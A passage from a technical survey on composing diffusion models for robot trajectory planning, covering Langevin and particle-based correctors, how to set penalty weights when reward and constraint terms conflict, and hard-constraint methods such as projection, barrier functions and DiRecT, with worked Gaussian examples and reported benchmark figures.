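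The result also holds after any rotation of the coordinates, because Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction. For example, the average height of a path and the differences between successive heights are orthogonal features, so the result could apply to a term on the average height and a term on the shape of the path, if the two features are independent in the recordings. It does not apply to a term on the robot's height at waypoint 32 and a speed limit between waypoints 32 and 33, since both depend on waypoint 32. Splitting one robot's path into an early and a late half fails near the middle, because neighbouring waypoints on a smooth path are strongly dependent.

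Most real requests to one robot overlap in this way. For example, "pass above the pillar" and "stay a metre from the workers" both act on the same few waypoints.

Bradley and colleagues also found that the choice of background matters. They trained models on pictures of a single object at a known position and combined several positions. With an empty scene as the background, the method placed several objects correctly but got worse as the number grew. With the unconditional model as the background, which always shows one object somewhere, the combined samples often contained no objects. A picture with two objects has probability zero under each of the conditionals, so the product cannot generate one. When the training pictures had one to five objects, the unconditional background worked fairly well, because specifying one object's position barely changes a picture with many other randomly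 placed objects.

The same thing could happen with a robot arm. If every recording moves one block, then "move block A" and "move block B" never occur together, and dividing by the unconditional model would not make them compatible. Recordings in which no block moves would be a better background. An exact product has zero probability wherever any one expert does, so combinations of goals absent from the training data must come from the choice of background or from a network's errors at the edges of its data.

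### Langevin steps at each noise level

When the terms overlap, the summed score is still useful. At each noise level it is the true score of the product of the noised experts, and at zero noise that product is the right one. In the Gaussian example, the variance $(1+v)/2$ falls smoothly from 50 to 1/2. The reverse diffusion step simply doesn't carry samples from one of these distributions to the next, so Du and colleagues add steps that do:

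1. Draw a sample from pure noise.
2. At the current noise level, compute the composed score $s$ and update the sample to $x+hs+\sqrt{2h}\,z$, where $h$ is a small step size and $z$ is fresh noise. This is a Langevin step.
3. Repeat step 2 several times without changing the noise level.
4. Move to the next lower noise level and continue until no noise is left.

On images, they also take one ordinary reverse step at the start of each level. They had to remove the step in most diffusion code that clips intermediate values to between −1 and 1, because it tended to produce samples with uniform textures.

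Repeating an ordinary reverse step at one noise level is almost Langevin sampling, but the noise added at each step is too small by a factor of $\sqrt2$. *Stack It Up!* (2025), which predicts the positions of stacked objects, therefore multiplies the noise by $\sqrt2$. Without this factor, the chain samples the square of the intended distribution, so the variance in the Gaussian example is 1/4 instead of 1/2. Du and colleagues describe this as a temperature of $1/\sqrt2$, but under the usual convention, where temperature divides the log-probability, the temperature is 1/2.

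A finite Langevin step size $h$ also introduces error. For a Gaussian target with variance $S$, the chain's variance converges to $S/(1-h/2S)$, so $h=S/10$ makes it about 5% too large. In the two-expert example, ten such steps at the last noise level raise the variance from 1/3 to 0.50, toward a limit of 0.53. Larger steps move the chain faster but leave it further from the target, and at $h=2S$ the chain diverges. If a trajectory distribution is narrow in some directions and wide in others, the narrow ones require small steps in every direction. *Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference under Simulator Misspecification* (2026) discusses this stiffness and notes that the number of steps can vary across noise levels.

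Touron and Cardoso (2026), in *Theoretical guidelines for annealed Langevin dynamics in compositional simulation-based inference*, derive rules for the step size, the number of steps per level and the number of levels that guarantee a chosen accuracy. They study how to estimate a simulator's parameters from several observations, where the method also sums learned scores. The guarantee accounts for the error in the scores, which extra steps cannot remove.

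Du and colleagues tested the sampler on a product of two two-dimensional distributions, a ring of eight Gaussians and a thin vertical strip. The average log-likelihood of the samples under the true product was −6.5 with reverse diffusion and 1.8 with Langevin steps. Reverse diffusion with more noise levels, using as much computation as the Langevin sampler, reached only −2.9, so adding noise levels improves the samples but does not make them accurate.

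Langevin steps can also fail entirely. Du and colleagues' method failed to produce the product of two experts that did not overlap, which no method could do. Bradley and colleagues found that correctors failed to combine object colours that differ from the background in the same colour channels, even though the product is the right distribution in theory. One possible explanation they offer is that a composition can change abruptly between two noise levels even when each expert changes smoothly. In the room with the pillar, this would happen if the composed distribution favoured lower crossings at one noise level and upper crossings at the next. Late in sampling, small steps would have to carry the path through the pillar, so corrections are most useful early, while a path can still switch sides.

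### Energy networks and the accept-reject test

A Metropolis test removes the step-size error. After each proposed move from $x$ to $x'$, the sampler accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{p(x')\,k(x\mid x')}{p(x)\,k(x'\mid x)}\right)$$

and otherwise stays at $x$. Here $k(x'\mid x)$ is the probability density of proposing $x'$ from $x$. The normalising constant cancels, but the test still needs the ratio of $p(x')$ to $p(x)$, and an ordinary diffusion network gives only gradients. Du and colleagues therefore train a network that outputs one number, the log-probability up to a constant, and differentiate it to obtain the noise estimate. They found the negative squared length of an ordinary network's output to be the most stable choice. It has an upper limit, so the chain can't run off to infinity in search of higher probability.

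The differentiation requires a second backward pass, which doubles memory and compute. The test also makes tuning easier, because the acceptance rate shows whether the steps are too large. Du and colleagues aimed for an acceptance rate of about 60% with Langevin steps and 70% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a variant that gives the sample momentum and follows it for several steps before testing.

They ran a test like Liu and colleagues' on combining object positions, training on 200,000 pictures of one to five cubes. The figures below are the share of generated pictures in which a classifier found every requested cube in place. All samplers used the same number of network evaluations.

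| Network and sampler | 1 cube | 3 cubes | 5 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, reverse diffusion | 70.8% | 66.3% | 57.4% |
| Ordinary, Langevin | 75.0% | 71.8% | 60.2% |
| Ordinary, Hamiltonian | 79.1% | 73.6% | 62.3% |
| Energy, Langevin with test | 85.4% | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| Energy, Hamiltonian with test | 91.6% | 80.1% | 72.7% |

Du and colleagues conclude that composition fails because of the sampler, not the model. Their two-dimensional result supports this well, but the cube results support it only partly. With one cube there is nothing to compose, and the formula reduces to the ordinary conditional score, yet better sampling still raises accuracy from 71% to 92%. From one cube to five, reverse diffusion keeps 81% of its accuracy and the best sampler keeps 79%. Much of the gain may therefore come from better sampling in general rather than from correcting the error introduced by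 summing the scores.

The largest improvement came when the second expert was a classifier, the closest image equivalent of a planner's reward term. On ImageNet, a separate classifier confidently assigned 19% of the pictures to the requested class with reverse diffusion, 66% with Langevin steps, and 95% with the energy network and Hamiltonian steps. Image quality stayed about the same by a standard measure.

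The more sophisticated samplers can take five times as long as ordinary diffusion sampling. The number of steps per noise level ranged from 2 Hamiltonian steps for text-to-image models to 40 Langevin steps for the cubes. For a planner with three labels and 20 denoising steps, adding ten Langevin steps at every level would raise the number of network evaluations from 80 to 880.

### Weighted particles

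The other approach leaves the sampler's moves alone and corrects the population instead. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, run a batch of samples, called particles, and give each one a weight. For a product of two experts, the procedure is:

1. Move every particle with the usual summed-score update and fresh noise.
2. Increase the logarithm of its weight by $\delta\,\langle s_1,s_2\rangle$, the inner product of the two scores times the drop in noise variance.
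3. Resample the batch in proportion to the weights, so that heavy particles get copied and light ones disappear, then reset the weights.
4. Repeat at the next noise level.

The sampler has already computed both scores, so the weights need no extra network evaluations. In the Gaussian example, the inner product of the scores is $x^2/(1+v)^2$, so particles far from the centre get more weight. If the particles have the intended variance $(1+v)/2$, then per unit decrease in $v$ the score removes 2 from the variance, fresh noise adds 1 and the weights add 1/2. The variance therefore falls by 1/2, which matches the change in the intended variance. For classifier-free guidance, the log-weight grows by $\tfrac{\delta}{2}\omega(\omega-1)$ times the squared difference between the conditional and unconditional scores. This increment is zero at $\omega=1$, where the method is already exact.

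The weights vary too much when there are many dimensions. Suppose we reweight only at the end, so that samples of variance 1/3 represent a variance of 1/2. In 10 independent dimensions, this leaves the equivalent of about one useful particle in four, and in 128 dimensions about one in 100 million. A smooth path varies in far fewer than 128 independent ways, so a planner would probably fall between these two cases. Resampling at every step avoids one extreme reweighting at the end, but it can fill the batch with copies of a few ancestors.

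Skreta and colleagues found that the method in its plain form gave nearly identical pictures across a batch with the image model Stable Diffusion XL, so they ran a batch of 64 for every picture they kept. They also tried a milder version that divided the weights by a constant and resampled only partially, which gave about 16 distinct pictures from a batch of 1,024. On just eight prompts, each asking for two objects in two colours, an automatic checker scored ordinary guidance at 0.16, the plain version at 0.27 and the milder one at 0.28. Both versions used about 64 times as many samples per picture as ordinary guidance, and a lower guidance weight (5.5 instead of 7.5).

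Another experiment tested a true product by designing molecules that should bind to two proteins at once, using 14 pairs of proteins. With a weight of 1 on both experts, resampling barely changed the product of the two predicted binding scores (69.0 without it and 69.8 with it; higher is better). With a weight of 2, resampling raised the product from 68.1 to 75.5 but lowered the measure of diversity from 0.88 to 0.81. Only the difference at the larger weight is worth noticing, because the standard deviations were around 20 or more.

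Particles are also useful in planning because their weights don't need gradients. *Learn Feasibility Once, Optimize All Objectives* (2026) keeps the dynamics of a pretrained diffusion model unchanged and applies the objective only through weights. A rule such as "go through this point on the way" could be applied this way, as long as some particles happen to satisfy it.

### Correctors on trajectories

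Most robotics work with Langevin correctors is about arranging objects, not planning paths over time. *Compositional Diffusion-Based Continuous Constraint Solvers* (2023) trains a diffusion model for each type of constraint, combines the models to fit the problem, and samples with Langevin steps at each noise level. *Set It Up* (2025) does something similar for tabletop arrangements, as does *Stack It Up!* for stable structures.

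Planners that produce trajectories often skip the correction. Briden and colleagues acknowledge that reverse diffusion does not sample the exact product, and give an upper bound on the score error that grows with the number of models. They still use reverse diffusion because their rocket trajectories are only first guesses for an optimiser, which is a good reason if a later step enforces the constraints. *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026) runs a composed score through DDIM to control a robot and bounds how far the score error can move the resulting command. The paper calls its simplest bound conservative because it compounds the worst case at every noise level. In the Gaussian example, the deterministic sampler had the larger error.

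Joining short segments into one long path adds another problem, because the stitched update is generally not the gradient of any log-probability. *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (Sun, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) corrects this with an energy function.

Particle methods reached robot control in 2026. *BayesFP* (2026) applies Feynman-Kac sampling to flow-based policies, which are closely related to diffusion models, and *P3* (2026) uses particle methods for diffusion-based control under constraints.

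*Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) steers several diffusion models with a reward and avoids misleading clean estimates by computing the reward on finished samples. At 51 evenly spaced times, it continues each particle's denoising to the end to get such a sample. If the continuations use the same step size, they add roughly 25 full denoising runs per particle, and the paper's test on a known distribution used 100,000 particles for each model. A robot that replans after every action could not do anything close to that much computation.

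## Setting weights when terms conflict

A sampler that draws exactly from the product of distributions can still return unsafe plans if the weights are wrong. The user normally sets one weight for the reward and one for each soft constraint, which is a penalty that other terms can outweigh. Langevin steps and weighted particles do not help choose these weights, because they only make the sampled plans follow the product defined by the weights more closely.

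### A reward against one penalty

Suppose a plan is a single number $x$, the distance in metres that a robot advances, and the recordings follow the prior $\mathcal N(0,1)$. A reward $rx$ favours advancing, but a work area begins at $x=1$. Beyond that line the plan pays a penalty of $\tfrac c2(x-1)^2$. Up to a constant, the log-probability of a plan is

$$-\tfrac12x^2+rx-\tfrac c2\max(0,\,x-1)^2$$

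If $r$ is at most 1, the most likely plan is $x=r$ and the penalty never acts. For larger $r$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x=\frac{r+c}{1+c},\qquad\text{violation}=x-1=\frac{r-1}{1+c}$$

With $c=10$, the violation is 0.18 metres for $r=3$ and 0.45 metres for $r=6$. The penalty is the same in both cases, so tuning a penalty weight with one reward gives little information about its effect with another. No finite $c$ brings the violation to zero. Limiting it to 0.05 metres requires $c=39$ for $r=3$ and $c=99$ for $r=6$.

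The planner returns samples, which are typically worse than the most likely plan. With exact sampling at $r=3$ and $c=10$, 61% of plans would cross the line, and 12% would cross it by more than half a metre.

A squared penalty pushes only weakly near the line, while a linear penalty $b(x-1)$ pushes with constant strength $b$ as soon as the plan crosses. If $b$ is at least $r-1$, the most likely plan stops exactly at the line (in optimisation this is an exact penalty). With $r=3$ and $b=10$, 23% of samples still cross, though most only slightly. But the gradient of the linear penalty jumps at the line, which can make sampling jerky. Many planners therefore use smooth penalties, including the driving planner in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026). That planner also applies its guidance to positions, and braking and swerving follow from them.

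### Adding a second penalty

Adding a second penalty, also of weight 10, for $x$ below 2 moves the most likely plan to $33/21=1.57$ when $r=3$. The violation of the first constraint rises from 0.18 to 0.57, even though its penalty weight hasn't changed, and the second constraint is violated by 0.43.

No plan could satisfy both of those constraints, but adding a second penalty can increase the violation of the first constraint even when some plan satisfies both. Suppose the plan has a second coordinate $y$ with its own prior $\mathcal N(0,1)$, and the second constraint is now $x+y\ge3$. The plan $x=1$, $y=2$ meets both constraints, but the most likely plan is $x=1.32$, $y=1.53$, so the violation of the first constraint rises from 0.18 to 0.32. The prior makes a large $y$ improbable, so the optimum reduces the second penalty partly by raising $y$ and partly by pushing $x$ further past its limit.

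A constraint written as a 0/1 factor can't loosen another in this way, because multiplying by another 0/1 factor only removes plans. With soft constraints, anyone who adds a term has to measure all the earlier ones again.

### Gradients of different sizes

The effect of a weight depends on the units of its term. Writing the limit in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the squared penalty by 10,000 for the same $c$. Jeon and colleagues used guidance strengths of 62.5 for picking up gold in a maze, 100 for a robot arm and 0.1 for a simulated ant, all with the same method. These numbers cannot be compared because the rewards differ in form and scale.

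Zhang and Guo (2026), in *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning*, guide a planner with a learned reward model $\hat R$ and a learned transition model $\hat T$, which predicts the next state. The combined gradient is

$$g=\sum_t\nabla\hat R(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\sum_t\nabla\log\hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time $t$. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reward and consistency with the dynamics, and a second parameter, 0.001 in their experiments, scales the whole sum. The transition term acts as a soft constraint that the plan be physically possible. Its strength depends on the model's confidence as well as on $\lambda$. For a Gaussian model with standard deviation $s$, the gradient is the prediction error divided by $s^2$, so an error of 0.1 gives a gradient of 10 at $s=0.1$ and 1,000 at $s=0.01$.

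Removing the transition term from the guidance lowered the score on all six simulated walking and hopping datasets, by 1.1 to 4.4 points on scores of roughly 80 to 115. The drops were smallest on the datasets with the most expert data. The term's benefit is modest, and because the scores measure return, they do not show how often the plans broke the dynamics. The sensitivity analysis varies the weights of two training losses but not $\lambda$.

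One remedy is to put costs on a common scale before weighting them. *G2DP* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving planner that merges a map of predicted traffic, weighted 0.95, with a map of progress along the route, weighted 0.05, and keeps that ratio on every benchmark. *SearchDiffusion* (2026), a planner for robots that look for objects, uses hand-set weights, with the cost of nearing an observed obstacle weighted four times as heavily as that of nearing a suspected one.

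In *Non-Prehensile Multi-Object Placement with Mobile Robots via Diffusion-Based Trajectory Planning* (Pharand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a robot pushes boxes onto targets under five cost terms. At each denoising step, the planner drops any term whose cost is below a threshold, rescales each remaining gradient to length 1, multiplies it by a tuned factor and adds the results. This removes the gradients' original scales, so each factor directly sets the size of its term's contribution. But a tiny violation just above the threshold contributes as much as a large one, much as with a linear penalty. The rescaled sum is also generally not the gradient of any single cost, so no product of distributions describes what the planner samples from.

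### Weights that depend on the noise level

A weight that is right for finished plans is usually wrong for noisy ones. Take the prior $\mathcal N(0,1)$ again and add noise of variance $v$ to $x$. The clean estimate is the noisy value divided by $1+v$, and the uncertainty left in $x$ has variance $u=v/(1+v)$. If a planner reads a reward $rx$ off the clean estimate, it gets exactly the right gradient. If it reads a two-sided penalty $\tfrac c2(x-a)^2$ off the estimate, the gradient is too large, and the correct weight is

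$$c_v=\frac{c}{1+c\,u}$$

For $c=10$, the corrected penalty weight is 0.92 at $v=99$, 1.7 at $v=1$ and 5.2 at $v=0.1$, and it reaches 10 only when no noise remains. Even for $c=1000$, it is only about 1 at $v=99$. Because the reward weight needs no such correction, the right ratio of reward to penalty changes during sampling.

Published planners differ in when they apply guidance. Yu and colleagues guide only in the late steps, reasoning that the early steps set the overall shape of the path and that guidance gradients there would disrupt it. *SearchDiffusion* guides only in the last five steps. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* guides at low noise and increases the number of denoising steps from 10 to 20, with more of them at low noise. *Sum of Costs Diffusion with Dynamic Guidance for Motion Planning*, which adds up twelve collision costs for a robot arm, found that guiding from the start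 worked better. It solved 96.2% of problems when guidance began at the first of 256 steps and 90.9% when guidance began with 32 steps left.

Much of the disagreement may come from where the two kinds of planner evaluate the cost. The *G2DP* planner looks up its cost map at the noisy positions, which carry little information early in denoising, whereas the arm planner uses its estimate of the clean trajectory. Switching the arm planner to the noisy trajectory lowered its score by about five percentage points on all three test sets. The arm planner also denoises 500 plans at once and keeps the lowest-cost one that avoids collisions, so it can still return a usable plan when early guidance spoils many of them.

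That planner can also set its own starting point by waiting until the costs are most evenly spread across the 500 plans. This raised success from 96.2% to 96.9%, or about 12 more problems solved out of 1,800, which could be due to chance.

Some terms should act mainly at the start of denoising. *Trajectory-Level Mode Guidance for Controllable Diffusion-Based Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (2026) blends a rough route for part of the path into each robot's plan, with a weight that falls from 0.5 to 0 as the noise is removed. The route determines which way round the robot goes, and the model fills in the details.

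### The silent penalty

The clean estimate can also hide a violation entirely. In the room with the pillar, recorded crossings pass at +1 or −1 metre, except that one in a thousand now takes a wide detour at +3 or −3. Workers stand at +1 and −1, and a penalty applies within half a metre of either. Early in denoising, the clean estimate averages the two usual routes and comes out near 0. That is a metre from both workers, so the penalty and its gradient are zero, even though nearly every plan is heading for one of them.

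We can use the two-route formula for the clean estimate to calculate when the penalty becomes active. For an upper crossing with added noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty acts in 12% of cases at $\sigma=3$ metres, 33% at 2 metres, 73% at 1 metre and 97% at half a metre. By the time it acts in most cases, the plan has usually settled on one of the two common routes, and the penalty can only push it to the edge of the forbidden strip, at 0.5 or 1.5 metres, where no recorded path runs. A larger weight does not help early on, because it multiplies zero. The exact guidance term would push outwards almost from the start, because a larger noisy height is more likely to have come from a detour.

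Pharand and colleagues' placement cost penalises pushing a box too far 25 times as heavily as leaving it short, because the robot can correct a short push with another. If most predicted pushes fall short and a few go too far, the average endpoint is short and the heavy penalty doesn't apply. They therefore sample 16 outcomes for the same robot plan and compute a cost for each. When they combine the 16 gradients, they give the lowest-cost outcomes the most weight. This suits a goal of making success likely, but the rare overshoots contribute least to the combined gradient.

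In a test from identical starting states and noise, 3.6% of unguided plans put the box more than a centimetre too far, even though no training demonstration did so. Guidance reduced this to 2.6%, and cut the share more than two centimetres too far from 0.64% to 0.20%. Drawing 16 plans and keeping the one with the lowest cost worked better than gradient guidance, placing 61% of the boxes rather than 49% on the longest task at the tighter tolerance.

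### Several goals at once

Jeon and colleagues designed their Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner for rewards with several peaks, where plain guidance gets stuck. They prove a version of this for two peaks, a narrow one among the recorded trajectories and a wide one away from them. Guidance that starts from pure noise ends at the wide peak, while guidance that starts from a lightly noised, unguided plan ends at the narrow one. Their planner therefore samples a diverse set of plans first, then adds a little noise to parts of them and denoises again with guidance. The proof assumes that the best plan is among the recorded ones. If it isn't, the preference for plans near the recorded ones would make the best plan harder to find.

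In one test, a robot arm placed four blocks using a reward that combined three distance terms with weights 1, 1.5 and 2. The reward had a wide peak at a mediocre location and a narrow peak at the best location. Plain guidance with one sample scored 31, keeping the best of up to 24 guided samples scored 36, and the tree planner scored 67. Most methods other than the tree planner often stacked all four blocks in one place.

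The second test uses weights to express priority. A simulated ant has to visit four goals in order, and each goal contributes a bell-shaped reward. The heights are 4, 2, 0.5 and 0.25, and the widths are 0.05, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25. The tree planner found 66% of the goals, compared with 61% for best-of-many sampling and 1.5% for plain guidance, but it got the order right for only 34% of the goal pairs. Plain guidance used one sample and the other two methods used up to 256, so most of the gap between them may come from the number of samples.

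The poor ordering follows from the gradients. For a single waypoint 0.2 units from a goal, the gradient has a magnitude of about 0.00007 if that goal has the highest priority and 0.84 if it has the lowest. The highest-priority goal has 16 times the weight, which raises its peak, but the sampler follows the slope, and the peak is so narrow that the slope is nearly zero at that distance.

### Conflicting gradients and automatic weights

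Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards*, bound the error that a planner makes when it sums reward gradients computed on the clean estimate. Part of the bound is proportional to

$$G(G-1)\,\mu^2\,(1-\cos\phi)$$

where $G$ is the number of terms, $\mu$ the size of each gradient and $\cos\phi$ the average cosine of the angle between pairs. Going from two terms to six at the same average angle multiplies this part by 15. They use $1-\cos\phi$ as a conflict score, which is 0 when the gradients agree, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. Where the score is high, a small extra network, trained on the rewards of finished plans, takes over from the summed gradient.

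Plain summing performed badly in their baseline. A model that stacks cubes succeeded every time without added constraints. With summed guidance, its success rate fell to 12% when two new obstacles were added and to 9% when a smoothness term was added as well. The smoothness term also raised violations per run from 1.2 to 1.8, although the second count may include breaches of smoothness. The learned correction achieved 72% success with the obstacles alone and 61% with the smoothness term, with 0.1 and 0.4 violations per run. In a maze with two new obstacles, it raised success from 16% to 79%. The correction network for the maze took about ten minutes to train, which is too long for a robot that has just encountered a new obstacle.

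The conflict score is a useful warning, but it does not measure error directly. In the first example of this section, the reward pushes forward and the penalty pushes back at the optimum. Their score is 2, the maximum, even though the plan is exactly the one the weights specify. In the earlier example of two robots in separate rooms, the terms have perpendicular gradients and a score of 1, even though the plain sum is right.

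PCGrad, a simpler fix from multi-task learning, removes from each gradient the component that opposes another gradient. It helped slightly in the maze, where success rose from 16% to 27%, but reduced cube-stacking success to zero. The example with two incompatible penalties shows one way it can fail. Between $x=1$ and $x=2$, the reward and the second penalty oppose the first penalty, so PCGrad cancels all three. The prior then draws the plan back to $x=1$, which satisfies the first constraint but violates the second by a metre, regardless of the weights.

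Automatic weighting usually replaces the choice of a weight with another choice. *CFG-Policy* (2026) picks a single guidance weight during training by maximising the estimated value of the actions, subject to a minimum distance from the purely exploiting policy. That distance still has to be set, and the method sets it from a reference weight. The same approach would suit a safety constraint. The designer would set an acceptable violation rate and raise the penalty weight while the measured rate is above it. A limit such as "at most one plan in a hundred" is easier to justify than a penalty weight of $c=40$.

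### Running a weight sweep

A sweep of the first example, with $r=3$ and exact sampling, gives the following:

| Penalty weight $c$ | Average return $3x$ | Plans over the line | Violation exceeded by 1 plan in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 98% | 5.1 m |
| 10 | 3.1 | 61% | 1.10 m |
| 40 | 2.5 | 38% | 0.51 m |
| 160 | 2.2 | 21% | 0.23 m |
| 640 | 2.0 | 11% | 0.11 m |

Past $c=10$, each fourfold increase in the weight roughly halves the worst violation and cuts the violation rate by a little less than half. The most likely plan's violation shrinks fourfold at the same time, so a sweep that tracks only that plan would be far too optimistic. For a real planner, the procedure is:

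1. Fix the sampler, the number of denoising steps, the guidance schedule and the number of candidate plans. A change in any of these changes what a weight does.
2. Choose a set of test problems and reuse the same starting noise for every setting, so that differences come from the weights.
3. Run each term alone and record the size of its gradient next to that of the learned score at several noise levels. This shows which terms will dominate and whether a penalty stays at zero until late.
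4. Vary the penalty weight over several powers of ten, including zero, for at least three reward weights. With two penalties, vary each with the other switched on and off.
5. Plot the return, the violation rate and the worst violation against the penalty weight on a logarithmic axis, with one curve per reward weight and separate violation plots for each constraint.
6. Pick a setting and test it on new problems. Finding no violation in 300 independent plans only shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%.

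The violation curves should fall smoothly as the penalty weight rises. If the worst violation starts rising again, the steps are probably too large for the penalty. In the example, plain gradient steps of size $h$ settle only if $h<2/(1+c)$, which is 0.18 for $c=10$. With $h=0.3$, the plan jumps around within the range of 0.2 to 1.6 metres and never settles. In a full trajectory, this can appear as a zigzag between neighbouring waypoints. A good check is to double the number of denoising steps and halve each guidance push, because a stable setting gives nearly the same plans.

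A weight can also be too high without causing oscillation. The plan may satisfy the penalty but move away from the recorded trajectories, so the robot may be unable to follow it. Yang, Lee and Han (2026) call this manifold rupture in *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*. They prove that a denoising step increases the expected squared distance from the recordings if the outward part of the safety push exceeds the largest possible score by a certain margin. The learned score is usually large late in denoising, so this condition is easier to meet earlier. In a sweep, rupture appears as a low violation rate in the plans but failures in execution, so the violation rate should be measured on executed runs as well as on plans.

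Raising the weight further is rarely practical. In the example, reducing the violation rate to 1% would take a weight of about 87,000, which would make the largest stable step about 8,000 times smaller than at $c=10$. Projection and barrier methods avoid this by building the limit into the sampling procedure.

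## Enforcing constraints that must not be broken

A hard constraint is a limit that the sampling procedure enforces, so no reward can outweigh it. The allowed set $S$ contains every trajectory that satisfies the limits. To enforce them, a planner needs $S$ in a form that a program can check, such as a formula or a distance map. The methods below differ mainly in whether they force the noisy trajectory or the clean estimate into $S$.

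### Projecting each denoising step

Projection replaces a trajectory with the closest allowed one:

$$\Pi_S(\tau)=\arg\min_{\tau'\in S}\|\tau'-\tau\|^2$$

For the limit $x\le1$, the projection is the smaller of $x$ and 1. A waypoint inside the pillar moves straight out from the centre to the edge. A speed limit takes more work. Moving one waypoint changes its distance to both neighbours, so the program has to solve for the whole path at once. The projected diffusion method that Christopher, Baek and Fioretto introduced in 2024 puts this operation inside the sampler:

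1. Take an ordinary denoising step.
2. Project the resulting noisy trajectory onto $S$.
3. Start the next denoising step from the projected trajectory, and return the last projection as the plan.

The plan satisfies the limits regardless of the network's output, provided that $S$ is not empty and the solver finds a point in it. Solvers do this reliably for convex sets, where every blend of two allowed plans is also allowed. Speed limits and joint limits give convex sets, but the space around an obstacle is not convex, because a blend of a path above the pillar and a path below it can go through the pillar. For nonconvex sets, solvers improve the path locally and can stop without finding an allowed one.

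The guarantee comes entirely from the last projection. Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026) argue in *DiRecT* that the earlier ones can do harm, because the limits apply to the finished plan and noisy trajectories need not satisfy them. Suppose the waypoints of a finished crossing are 0.1 metres apart and the speed limit allows 0.15. With added noise of standard deviation 1 metre, neighbouring waypoints are typically about 2 metres apart. Projecting onto the speed limit removes almost all of that noise. The network then receives a smooth path labelled as a very noisy one, a combination it never saw in training, so its next estimate is unreliable.

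### Barrier conditions inside the sampler

A control barrier function $b(x)$ measures the safety margin of a state: it is positive inside the allowed region, zero on the edge and negative outside. Control engineers normally use one while a robot is moving, to rule out commands that would carry it over the edge. *CoBL-Diffusion* (2024) turned barrier functions into guidance terms, which leaves the constraint soft. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, applied the condition to the denoising process instead, treating each denoising step as a movement that a controller may adjust:

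1. Take an ordinary denoising step and record the displacement $d$ that it proposes for each waypoint $x$.
2. Find the displacements closest to the proposed ones that satisfy, at every waypoint,

$$\nabla b(x)\cdot d+\kappa\,b(x)\ge0$$

3. Move the waypoints by those displacements and continue.

$\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 that combines the step length with the strength of the barrier. Xiao and colleagues allow a more general function of $b$. Step 2 is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints.

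For the limit $x\le1$, we can use $b=1-x$, so the condition becomes $d\le\kappa(1-x)$. With $\kappa=0.1$, a waypoint at 0.5 can advance by at most 0.05 in one step, and a waypoint at 3 must move back by at least 0.2. A violation therefore shrinks by at least 10% per step. A violation of 2 metres is reduced to at most about 0.24 metres after 20 steps and about 0.05 millimetres after 100.

The condition alone moves a waypoint towards the edge but not necessarily across it, so the proof for the basic version relies on the sampler's fresh noise to carry it inside. If each step has a chance $p$ of doing so, the chance of getting inside within $j$ steps is $1-(1-p)^j$. For $p=0.05$, that is 92% after 50 steps and 99.4% after 100. Once inside, the waypoint stays there. The theorem therefore guarantees safety "with almost probability 1". DDIM adds no noise, so this argument does not cover it.

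The theorem also assumes that $b$ is differentiable, that there are enough denoising steps, and that each step is very small. Larger steps can violate a curved constraint. For example, if a waypoint must stay within 1 metre of a point and is exactly on the boundary, the condition allows it to move 0.1 metres along the tangent, which puts it about 5 millimetres outside.

A waypoint that satisfies the limit early, while it is still mostly noise, can't cross back, and it may get stuck on the wrong side of an obstacle. Xiao and colleagues propose two remedies. The first adds slack to the condition, reduces the slack to zero by the end, and then runs extra denoising steps (50 in their maze test). The second starts with a limit loose enough to include the initial noise and tightens it to the real limit by the last step. The theorem for this time-varying version has no probability qualifier.

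In the maze test, the unguided planner violated the constraints by 0.98 and 0.89 on the paper's scale, while the barrier versions violated them by less than a millionth. The average score fell from 1.02 to between 0.76 and 0.81 with the barriers, although scores varied by about 0.7 or 0.8 from plan to plan. The time per denoising step rose from 0.007 to 0.106 seconds. On a simulated robot arm with joint limits, the average reward rose from 0.65 to 0.93, perhaps because the limits prevented collisions.

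### Constraining only the finished plan

DiRecT, the method of Giaretta and colleagues, leaves the noisy trajectory free to violate the limits and corrects the clean estimate. They start from an optimal control problem: change the sampler as little as possible, subject to the final trajectory being allowed. Solving that exactly would mean optimising through every remaining network evaluation, so they look only one step ahead and use the clean estimate to stand for the rest of the process. This is the receding-horizon idea from control, in which a controller solves a short problem, takes one step and solves again. Each step goes as follows:

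1. Take an ordinary denoising step to get a proposal $\bar\tau_{k-1}$.
2. Run the network on the proposal to get its clean estimate $\hat\tau_0$.
3. Find an allowed plan near that estimate, with an optional cost $C$ such as path length:

$$\tau^\star=\arg\min_{\tau\in S}\;\lambda C(\tau)+c_k\|\tau-\hat\tau_0\|^2$$

4. Shift the noisy trajectory by the same correction, $\tau_{k-1}=\bar\tau_{k-1}+\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{k-1}}\,(\tau^\star-\hat\tau_0)$.
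5. At the last step, return $\tau^\star$ itself.

The weight $c_k$ comes from the noise schedule. In the speed-limit example, step 3 slows down the estimated path. Step 4 moves the noisy path accordingly but keeps its noise, so the network still receives the kind of input it was trained on.

Giaretta and colleagues prove that the plan satisfies the constraints if the solver finds a feasible solution to the last problem. Projecting once, at the end, gives the same guarantee. The earlier corrections are meant to bring the sampler to a point where the last problem is easy to solve and the solution still resembles the recordings. Like a soft penalty, they can miss a violation that doesn't appear in the clean estimate, but the last step would still catch it.

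### How DiRecT performed

The first tests used a ball in a simulated maze with extra obstacles not in the training data. The two layouts are called "broad" and "narrow", and narrow is harder. Each method made 100 plans for the same start and goal, and a simple tracking controller then drove the ball along each plan. Every method except the unguided planner also had to respect a linear model of the ball's motion, fitted to about four million recorded transitions.

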